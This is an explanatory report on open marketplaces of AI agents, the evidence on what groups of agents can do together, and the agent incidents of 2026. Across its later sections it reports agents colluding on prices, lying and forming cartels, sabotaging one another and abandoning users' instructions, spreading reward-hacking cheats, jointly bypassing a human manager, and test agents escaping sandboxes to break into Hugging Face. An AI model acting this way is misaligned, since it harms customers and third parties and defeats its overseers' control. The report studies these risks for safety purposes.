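# Who detects and stops new capabilities in open marketplaces of AI agents?

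## What is an open marketplace of AI agents, and who takes part in it?

An AI agent is a program that runs on an AI model, pursues a task over many steps, and acts through outside services such as search engines, databases and payment systems. In an agent marketplace, agents with different owners find one another and exchange services. The marketplace is open if no single party decides who may take part. The two technical standards behind such marketplaces date from November 2024 and April 2025. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, observes that most methods for making AI safe assume one powerful system in the hands of one developer. That assumption can fail in a marketplace, where a temporary group of agents from several companies may do the work.

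### Agents, tools and orchestrators

A tool is any outside service or program that an agent can call to do a defined job and return a result. One request from a person can lead to several calls. For example, when someone asks ChatGPT for help preparing a meeting, it may check a calendar, search recent Slack messages and emails, and open documents in Google Drive (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless*, 2026).

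The common standard for these calls is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024. A tool's provider sets up an MCP server, a program that offers the tool in a standard form, and any agent that supports MCP can use it.

Agents can also hand work to other agents. The common standard for this is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. An agent's owner publishes an agent card, a structured description of what the agent can do and how to reach it. Another agent can read the card and send a task without needing a human to arrange the handover. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), before A2A, engineers had to write new integration code for each pair of agents from different frameworks. A directory of agents or tools is called a registry.

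An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, hands the parts to other agents and assembles the results. The role is specific to each job, so an agent that takes on part of a task is also an orchestrator if it hires other agents to do that part. Composition is the general term for joining agents and tools from different parties into one chain or network.

### A financial report with four owners

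Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with a financial analysis report. Agent A, the orchestrator, delegates data gathering to agent B, which searches for market news and corporate filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, works out trends from the figures and the market news. Agent A then writes the summary.

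The paper does not specify who owns the four agents. Suppose each has a different owner: an investment adviser runs A, a news-search company runs B, a document-processing firm runs C, and a company that sells data analysis runs D. A client of the adviser asks for a report on a manufacturer. Agent A looks in a registry, reads a few agent cards, picks B and sends it a request for recent news and filings. B calls a search engine and perhaps a paid archive, and returns the results. A forwards the filings to C, then sends C's figures and B's news to D, and puts the report together from the answers.

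The adviser sees the most. It can record the client's request, every message that A sent or received, and the finished report. It cannot see which sources B searched and rejected, which AI model C runs on, or whether D did the sums itself or passed them to a fifth agent. B's owner sees a request for news about a manufacturer and B's calls to the search engine. B's owner does not learn that the news is for a financial report, or that C and D exist, unless A mentions it. C's owner sees a set of filings and a list of figures to extract. D's owner sees a table of numbers with some context, and cannot independently check that the numbers match the filings. The search engine, one step further from the adviser, receives a query from B.

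Some of these gaps in visibility exist even when one company owns the whole system. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, moved three specialist agents of their in-house assistant behind A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about an answer's origin for a second person to check it. Eon would still choose A2A again. But it could fix such gaps on both sides of the exchange itself, while four unrelated parties would first have to agree on a fix.

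Owners often want this limited view. The adviser has no reason to tell a news-search company about its client, and D's owner may regard its methods as a trade secret. But a limited view can also hide a harmful purpose. If the client wanted the same news and figures in order to write convincing fake invoices to the manufacturer, B, C and D could receive much the same requests as before.

### The parties and what each can see

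In the example, an agent's owner is its deployer, the party that puts it to use. Other parties are also involved. The table gives each party's usual position, though contracts and technical choices can change how much a party can see.

| Party | What it controls | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (trains the model) | The model's training and safeguards, and access to the model if the developer hosts it | Text that passes through the hosted model; nothing if others run their own copy |
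| Agent builder (makes the agent) | The agent's instructions, design and default limits | Its own tests; live use only if the deployer shares records |
| Deployer (puts the agent to use) | Whether the agent runs, with what permissions and what budget | The agent's messages and tool calls, but not what happens inside the agents it hires |
| Tool provider | Access to the tool, and its price | Calls to the tool, seldom their purpose |
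| Marketplace operator (runs the marketplace or registry) | Listings and rules of entry | Who offers what; the work itself only if it runs through the operator's systems |
| Protocol steward (maintains the shared standard) | The text of the standard | No traffic |
| Payment network | Whether a payment goes through | Payer, payee and amount |
| User | The request, and any step that needs the user's approval | The result, and whatever the agent displays on the way |

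The Agentic AI Foundation, which works under the Linux Foundation, is now the protocol steward for both MCP and A2A. By its own count, it had 305 member organisations by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The members include direct competitors, who would find it hard to accept a standard that one of them owned. Under this arrangement, the foundation is the only organisation common to every A2A exchange, but it takes no part in the exchanges themselves.

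One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that keep working after the user has left. OpenAI trains the model, builds the agent, and gives each Dot its own cloud computer and browser. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the Dots reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugin ecosystem. A company in that position can see much more of a chain of work than any of the four owners in the financial report example.

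### Open and closed settings

The most closed setting is one company's own team of agents. Two Uber employees told the Agentic AI Foundation that the company has more than 1,500 agents active each month, which complete over 60,000 runs a week. Uber runs the gateway that connects these agents to its internal services, and it examines outside companies' MCP servers much more strictly than its own. Because Uber owns all of these agents, it can switch off either one if something goes wrong between two of them.

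A company-run store, such as OpenAI's plugin ecosystem, admits outsiders on the company's terms. The apps belong to many firms, but OpenAI decides which ones to admit and can remove an app for every Dot at once.

In an open network, no party can exclude a participant from the whole network. Anyone can publish an agent card, and any agent that finds the card can send a task. Individual owners may still set their own rules, such as refusing a caller, demanding payment, or dealing only with agents they recognise.

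Openness describes who may enter a marketplace. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate term, permeability, for how far the agents' dealings affect everyone else. An impermeable agent economy is sealed off from the human economy, like a simulated market for experiments, while a permeable one trades with it freely. A closed team of agents can be highly permeable. For example, one of Uber's agents produces about 1,800 code changes a week that go into the company's software. An open marketplace where agents spend real money is permeable almost by definition. The paper also distinguishes economies that somebody designs from those that grow up as people adopt agents. It notes that there may be no single party with access to the state of the whole economy, since the participants in an open marketplace answer to many different people and organisations.

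### What exists in late 2026

Agents use MCP very heavily to connect to tools. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. More than 4.5 billion of the roughly 5 billion downloads since launch came in the past year. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because an automated system may fetch the same package many times a day, but MCP calls have also grown quickly. The Agentic AI Foundation reported that calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, and more than doubled in August alone. Without the number of calls in January, this shows the speed of growth better than the amount of use.

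Traffic between agents is harder to measure. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported over 150 supporting organisations in April, and the A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) gave the same figure in August. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms. But an organisation can support a standard without sending any tasks over it, and Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A.

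The best-described uses involve partners who know each other. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside other companies' apps. The Agentic AI Foundation reported that Tencent's WeChat is connecting to Huawei's assistant and those of other phone makers, so that a person can ask the assistant to send a WeChat message or start a call, under a double authorisation. These agents have different owners, unlike those in a company's internal team, but a platform owner still sets the terms.

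Consumer agents began talking to one another in September 2026, when the start-up Instinct, whose assistant works by text message and phone, let its users' agents make plans and share files directly with their friends' agents. The founder, Noah Shinn, says the network has handled more than 300,000 acts of coordination, as 林 and 郑 reported in *没有App、14个人、免费用*, an article in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn. WeChat is testing a similar feature that requires the user's confirmation at every step. Hylak recounts in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (2026) that one Instinct user had his agent ask his sister's agent for her Netflix code. Hylak distinguishes such exchanges from the work of helper agents inside one product, because each agent holds one person's private information and deals with someone else's agent. Although the agents have many owners, Instinct's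 network is not an open marketplace, because the company decides who takes part and only its customers can join.

The fullest count of open listings comes from an independent tracker, AgentMarketIndex. Its *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* showed 78,140 listed MCP servers on 5 December 2026, nearly all from the official MCP registry, and 136,559 entries under x402, a standard that lets software pay for a service request by request. These counts do not show how much the listings are used. Nobody can measure installations for 53,334 of the MCP servers, and no MCP registry publishes usage, buyers or revenue. Among the 200 most-installed servers, ten account for about three quarters of the installations.

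Large open directories of tools already exist, as do the means for strangers' agents to hire each other. How often this happens is unknown, because none of these figures measures how many tasks pass between agents whose owners have never dealt with each other. The financial report involving four unacquainted owners is technically possible today, but probably still unusual.

Claims about larger agent economies are forecasts. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, predicts that a vast and permeable agent economy will arise by accident unless somebody changes course. *Distributional AGI Safety*, also by Tomašev and colleagues, adds the hypothesis that human-level general intelligence may first appear spread across a network of agents, and it states that its framework concerns a future large-scale network rather than the present one. According to the paper, the network's growth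 depends on cost. The network will stay sparse if deploying and connecting agents remains expensive, but if standards bring the cost of integration close to zero, its complexity could outrun the safety measures.

Since then, A2A has reached a stable version and Google Cloud and PayPal have been adding a payment layer to it, both of which lower the cost. Meta is promoting another open standard for communication between agents. Some established businesses, however, are restricting outside agents. Delta says it has not permitted them to book its flights, United points to terms of use that forbid automated access, and Yelp admits only agents that pay for a licence, according to 林 and 郑. Agents may end up with an open standard for communicating with one another but no access to many businesses.

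### Emergent capability and emergent behaviour

An emergent capability is something a group of agents can do that no member can do alone with the same resources. An emergent behaviour is a pattern in how a group acts that nobody designed into its members, whether or not it adds a capability.

Tomašev and colleagues present producing the financial report as a capability that the group has but no single member does. The condition about resources makes this harder to establish. Agent A cannot produce the report alone because it lacks B's search, C's document reader and D's means of running code. If A had all of these, and the computing budget of all four agents, it might manage alone. In that case, the group has pooled its tools but can do no more than one well-equipped agent could. This distinction may matter less to someone worried about misuse, because a person who could never have assembled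 those tools can now hire agents that have them, one task at a time.

As an example of emergent behaviour, suppose that D slows down when it is busy, and that hundreds of orchestrators resend their requests whenever an answer is late. The repeated requests slow D further, until no orchestrator gets an answer. Nobody designed this jam, and it leaves the group able to do less than before. Collusion can fall under both terms, because selling agents that drift into matching each other's prices may hold a price that none of them could hold alone. Tomašev and colleagues list collusion and coordination failures among the harms that can't necessarily be predicted from established facts about individual agents. A tester can look for a capability by giving a group of agents a task, but the jam would appear only under real traffic, so somebody would have to be watching at the time.

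Nearly every party in the table can test its own part. A developer can test its model before release, a builder can try out its agent, and D's owner can confirm that D calculates correctly. None of these tests covers A, B, C and D together, because the group did not exist until A read some agent cards. The group may dissolve once the report is finished, and the next request may produce a different one. This leaves open who tests the combination and who monitors it while it runs.

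## Can a group of agents do what none of its members can?

The idea that very capable AI could arrive as a group of programs is older than today's agents. In 2019 the researcher K. Eric Drexler proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. Tomašev and colleagues summarise it as the view that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating many AI services, each doing a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent. They apply a similar idea to agents that can already call one another. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear spread across a network of less capable agents.

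### The case for a patchwork

The argument starts with the uneven skills of AI models. A model may reason at a doctoral level on one problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agent builders add to the unevenness, because instructions and checks that suit an agent to one kind of work can make it worse at others. Top models are also too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper agents that are good enough at one thing, and many kinds of specialist can find customers. Once these specialists can connect easily through MCP and A2A, the network can cover each member's gaps.

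Tomašev and colleagues think the change could be gradual, as more skilled agents join, or sudden. A sudden change would need only an orchestrator that is better at dividing tasks and choosing agents for each part, even if no other agent improved. They also consider networks without an orchestrator, in which agents buy skills from one another, and networks that hire people for narrow jobs such as physical errands. They warn that in any of these cases people may not immediately recognise what the network has become.

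In practice, an orchestrator may choose the wrong specialists, agents may misread one another, and the overhead of messaging may outweigh its benefits. Most of the relevant experiments are less than a year old, and their results are mixed.

### Measuring what the group adds

A group can outperform its members for reasons that have little to do with teamwork. Four agents use more computation than one, and a single model usually does better with more computation too. The members may also pool their skills or tools, as in the financial report. Any remaining advantage comes from coordination, in which agents improve one another's work by dividing it well, catching mistakes and completing half-finished ideas.

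The simplest useful measure compares the group with its best member on the same tasks and with the same total budget:

*group gain = success rate of the group − success rate of its best member, working alone with the group's whole budget*

The budget may be money, time or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Giving the group and the lone member equal budgets removes the effect of extra computation, and giving the lone member all the group's tools removes the effect of pooled access. To account for differences in skill, researchers can also compare the group with a perfect router, an imaginary dispatcher that sends each question to a member that would get it right alone, if there is one. A group that beats the perfect router has correctly answered questions that no member got right alone.

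Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) made almost exactly these comparisons in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*. Their team of agents consisted of OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. o3-mini reviewed the team's earlier attempts at 15 practice problems from a mathematics competition and proposed new strategies for working together, such as rules for who speaks in each phase and who acts as auditor. The researchers kept ten of these strategies and applied them unchanged to five sets of unseen problems in mathematics and physics. The team ran all ten strategies on each problem, and o3-mini picked an answer from the results.

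The best member alone got 48.8% right, and the team got 66.7%. When the best member worked through the same phases by itself, with about as much computation as the team, it got 58.7%. So roughly ten points of the team's 17.9-point lead came from extra computation, and 8.0 points came from working as a group. The team also beat the perfect router, which would have scored 59.0%. On one competition problem, all three members were wrong at first. o3-mini had the central idea but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the corrected reasoning, which led the team to an answer that none of the three had given initially.

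This is fairly strong evidence that coordination proper exists. It also gives some support to the idea that new capabilities can arrive suddenly, since the three models stayed the same and only their way of working changed. But unlike a group of strangers in a marketplace, the team had fixed members who had practised together. The researchers also deliberately chose models that were not too strong, to leave room for improvement.

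A second team, which answered questions on science, general knowledge and logic, did less well. It got 72.8% right, while a perfect router would have got 79.6%. At least one of the team's candidate answers was correct on 87.9% of the questions, so the team often found the right answer but failed to recognise it. Across all eight sets of problems, the team's advantage over its best member was largest where correct arguments are easy to tell from wrong ones. If this holds generally, groups should gain most on work such as mathematics or code, where somebody can check the result, and least on matters of judgement.

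### When extra agents help and when they hurt

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs on six kinds of work, using the same tools, instructions and reasoning budget throughout. Team agents either worked separately, reported to an orchestrator, debated as equals, or combined an orchestrator with direct exchanges. The table shows average success rates for the single agent and for whichever team design did best. Picking the best of four designs after seeing the results makes teams look somewhat better than they are.

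| Work | Single agent | Best team design | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| Business tasks with many tools | 62.9% | 66.4% | +3.5 |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +2.9 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +0.6 |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −1.1 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −22.2 |

The large gain was on work similar to the four-agent financial report. In teams with an orchestrator, one agent read the news, another read company filings, and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to search for everything in sequence and covered less ground. All the agents had the same tools, so pooled access cannot explain the difference. But the amount of computation was imperfectly matched. Across all six kinds of work, teams with an orchestrator took about 28 turns per task, while single agents took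 about seven.

Minecraft planning shows the opposite case. To make a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Each step depended on the one before, so the agents could not work in parallel, and their messages used up the budget. The worst team design succeeded on only 17.0% of these tasks.

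Kim and colleagues found that teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. Teams whose members worked separately, without anyone checking their work, did worst overall, scoring 37.0% against 46.6% for the single agent. Open marketplaces may have the same problem, because an orchestrator often cannot check how a hired agent reached its result. Extra agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This was the study's most robust result, and it is evidence against the patchwork hypothesis, because a group has less to add as individual models improve.

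*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent would have in view, and M the messages through which the members of a team share their work. The team members write M from C, so M cannot contain more information about Y than C does. In symbols, I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), where I is the amount of information one quantity gives about another. An agent that made perfect use of C would therefore do at least as well as the team.

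Real models use long or cluttered material imperfectly, so a team might win by filtering it. But in tests on questions that require combining several facts, Tran and Kiela found that a single agent matched or beat five team designs at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for a team and a single agent that an automated search had improved. The team led by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points when both made the same number of calls to the model, and the two tied at 73.9% when the team used two to three times as much computation.

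The inequality assumes that one agent can see all of C, but in an open marketplace often no agent can. The investment adviser's agent has no access to B's paid archive or D's private methods, and its owner may be unable to buy either outright. A group can then do what none of its members can, even if a single agent that saw all of C would do better still. Much of the capability that open marketplaces add may come from combining access in this way, but the controlled studies barely test this because they give every agent the same tools.

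Groups also have trouble using the skills they already have. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four different models, with no assigned roles, discuss each question for four rounds and then vote. The group scored below its best member on all five sets of questions, even though it used more computation. The gap was 10.5 points on a set of mathematics problems, but between half a point and two points on the other four sets, which is too small to mean much with 100 questions per set. In related ranking tasks, the transcripts showed agents proposing a compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger groups lost more of the expert's advantage. This habit of compromise also meant that one agent instructed to sabotage the group did little damage.

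When the researchers told the group which member was most expert on each question, the group beat the best single model on four of the five sets. A marketplace would need a trustworthy source of this information, perhaps a registry of agents' past performance.

### Anthropic's swarms

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes larger groups with more freedom. In one experiment, 45 agents running on the model Claude Mythos Preview looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them had the same instructions and access to a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

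The coordinating agents found 266 flaws over 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 over 6.5 million. The coordinating agents' rate was about three times as high, at 9.9 flaws per million tokens against 3.2, but the two groups searched different areas. Anthropic restricted the independent agents to each project's core directories, while the coordinating agents could search anywhere and made about half of their finds outside the core. Counting only finds in the core, the coordinating agents' rate drops to about 4.9 per million tokens. This slightly understates their rate in the core, because it includes tokens they spent elsewhere. At 4.9 per million, they would find about 32 flaws over 6.5 million tokens, against the independent agents' 21, and with counts this small the difference could be partly chance. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable within the core.

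So most of the threefold advantage seems to come from the freedom to choose where to look. Independent agents could have that freedom too, but Anthropic reports no run in which they did, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the forum added. The coordinating agents missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. But they built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that this will eventually beat uncoordinated search.

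Tokens may also be the wrong measure of budget for some purposes. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that real attackers gain more from using many agents than this test suggests, because agents working at the same time can do more before defenders respond. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 worked this way, using one another's discoveries.

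Finding flaws suits a group because one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's work. To test tasks whose parts depend more on each other, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Some groups were told only to form teams, others had fixed roles, and others had a chief executive who assigned tasks. How the groups were organised made little difference, and all of the games were bad. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, and players couldn't understand the interfaces.

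The groups differed more in how they shared work. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two older Claude models, proposed hundreds of changes to the common code, but many conflicted and the agents abandoned them. This problem was worse in larger groups. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely by keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and completed most of their changes. Newer models may therefore be better at working together as well as alone, which complicates the forecast that gains from teamwork will shrink as models improve.

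A third experiment tested whether groups can pool what their members know, using a task psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four share favour the wrong option, but each agent also has private facts that favour the right one when combined with the others'. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. For the other models the figure was 17% to 36%, worse than tossing a coin, because the shared facts mislead. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

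So the group gain was negative for every model when the lone agent had all the information, which it seldom would in a marketplace. Each agent in the test had only part of the evidence, and a group running on Mythos 5 usually reached a conclusion that the shared facts alone would not support. In the financial report example, agent C might notice a figure in the filings that contradicts the news from B. The report improves only if C mentions the figure and A gives it enough weight.

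Agents that give weight to other agents' claims risk being deceived. Anthropic also had an agent make decisions from the reports of four scripted informants, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could work out which informant was lying. At high rates of lying, Mythos 5 made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Anthropic points out that making agents more trusting or more suspicious would fix one of these problems and worsen the other. Human institutions handle this trade-off with reputations, courts and peer review, which agents mostly lack.

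### Harm among agents that follow their instructions

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of agent groups into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and in collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't. The paper also lists conditions that make problems more likely, including missing information, network effects and unstable feedback. Anderson quotes its warning that groups may develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". People can also exploit groups by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, as in the fake-invoice example.

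Anthropic produced all three failures without telling any agent to do harm. In the case closest to miscoordination, the agents had jobs to run on a computer system that could handle only a limited number, and they had no way to agree on turns. They wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Each agent's approach might have worked if it had been alone.

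To test for collusion, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost them all the same amount, and told each one to maximise its own profit. Economic theory suggests that such sellers should undercut one another until little profit remains. When the agents could message each other privately, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Banning private messages between selling agents would not be enough to keep their prices competitive.

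Training seems to affect how badly agents behave. Anderson recounts that after Anthropic trained Claude models for business and to resist hostile agents, they lied, formed illegal cartels and refused refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out that training for Opus 4.8. A developer can correct its own models this way, but the agents in an open marketplace come from many developers.

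The experiment on conflict began with an ordinary delegation mistake. Three agents running the same model were each told to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and none knew about the others. Over four hours they came to treat one another as saboteurs. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic calls this a turf war and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had first locked the others out.

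The truces were not always what the users would have chosen. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a speed contest between the three programming languages and let the winner keep the program. The agent using Rust looked for rules that would appear neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then dropped their users' instructions. In a real marketplace, two of three customers might find that their agents had agreed to give up the job.

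In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined how rule-breaking spreads from one agent to another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit a test, and an honest agent could submit correct code or report the error. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When this model's agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Of the agents that saw a shared record showing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

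Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a verdict, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

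Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours, but no verdicts on it, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12%.

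When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the effect nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Although all the tasks were programming problems with a broken test, the results show that testing an agent alone may reveal little about how it behaves in a group. The cheating rate of gpt-5.6-luna was 7% when it worked alone and reached 94% when it worked alongside certain other agents.

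### Correctable alone, uncorrectable together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people stop or change it. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of corrigible agents is not necessarily corrigible.

They build on an earlier model of a single agent that can act immediately, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. If the agent is unsure whether its action would do good, waiting is useful because the person will usually block a harmful action. Suppose two agents each control one advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. The manager knows what each campaign is worth but sometimes makes mistakes. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, and is quite uncertain about both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the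 second's.

If the second agent is switched off, the first prefers to wait, since waiting is worth 0.49 to it and acting 0.48. If the second agent is going to act, the first expects −0.18 from waiting and −0.10 from acting, because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. If the first agent is going to act, the second also does better by acting, which is worth 0.10 to it, than by waiting, which is worth 0.03. The only stable pair of choices in the game is for both agents to act, bypassing the manager.

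In general, an agent defers as long as |μ| ≤ σ²/2β, where μ is the value the agent expects its action to add, σ² is the variance of that estimate, and β measures how error-prone the person is. For one agent alone in the example, μ is 0.48 and the limit is 0.5, so it defers. When the other campaign is going ahead, μ is the expected change that the first campaign makes to the joint result. It is then 0.38 and the limit falls to 0.16, so the agent no longer defers.

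Correctability carries over to the group if the values of the actions add up. Agrawal and colleagues found that it can fail under many other rules, including some that differ only slightly from addition. Their result is mathematical and covers two agents that choose at the same moment and cannot communicate. Nobody has shown that real agents reason this way. Still, a builder's proof that an agent will defer when alone does not guarantee that a group of agents will. They expect harder problems where several people oversee different agents, as is normal in a marketplace.

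### Copies of one model and mixed marketplaces

Most of the evidence on harmful behaviour comes from groups of near-identical agents. Anthropic used only its own Claude models, and a single OpenAI model accounts for four fifths of the 20,111 agents in Vaid's study. Copies tend to do the same thing at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents switched to betrayal together. The job queue shows the drawback of this, though Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that digital agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to have clashing aims.

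Mixed groups might avoid some of this. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, though still less than people would in the same situation. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates how many independent agents a debate among agents is equivalent to. On one set of hard questions, the estimated limit was 1.18 for a team of copies, however large, and 1.86 for a mixed team. In *AgentFugue* (2026), models from four developers shared notes during long research tasks. All of them did better than they did alone, and the weaker models gained the most.

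Other studies found that mixing models can make a team worse. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports that six mixed teams scored 3.3 points lower on coordination, on average, than the same models did in teams of copies of a single model, though most of the mixed teams did better on basic tasks. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed set-ups. On average, mixed teams under an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed teams of equals scored 2.0 points higher.

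Little is known about how harmful behaviour would spread in a mixed group. Vaid tested one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where a teammate's accepted cheat was visible. Vaid also cites Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so Claude agents would not necessarily keep a mixed group from cheating. Neither result shows what happens when agents of both kinds share a record for weeks, with different owners, private instructions and money at stake. Developers rarely publish tests of this sort. When Anderson looked in August 2026, the only tests of groups in developers' published reports on their models were Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

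## Who noticed, and who stopped, the agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI owned all the agents, held their records and could switch them off, so it was far better placed to stop them than anyone in an open marketplace would be. Even so, it didn't begin shutting the agents down until nearly ten weeks after the first message.

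Most public knowledge of events inside OpenAI comes from its own technical report. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They examined what the agents did and why. OpenAI's monitoring and response were outside their scope, so they did not check the company's account of who knew what and when.

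### Early warnings at OpenAI

The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be sealed off from other systems. They could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, which made Artifactory a message board. By 26 May, agents were also reaching the internet through it. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), however, the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the board or grasp its significance.

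The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. This explanation was largely correct, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop, because they did not think the activity was serious enough.

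Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working, which drew a much stronger response. Responders found signs of a takeover with administrator rights, and on 5 July they took Artifactory offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version went into service on 6 July, and the rebuild incidentally erased the message board. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents regained internet access and started a new board. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, but agents stuck on hard tasks still had the same reasons to look for help.

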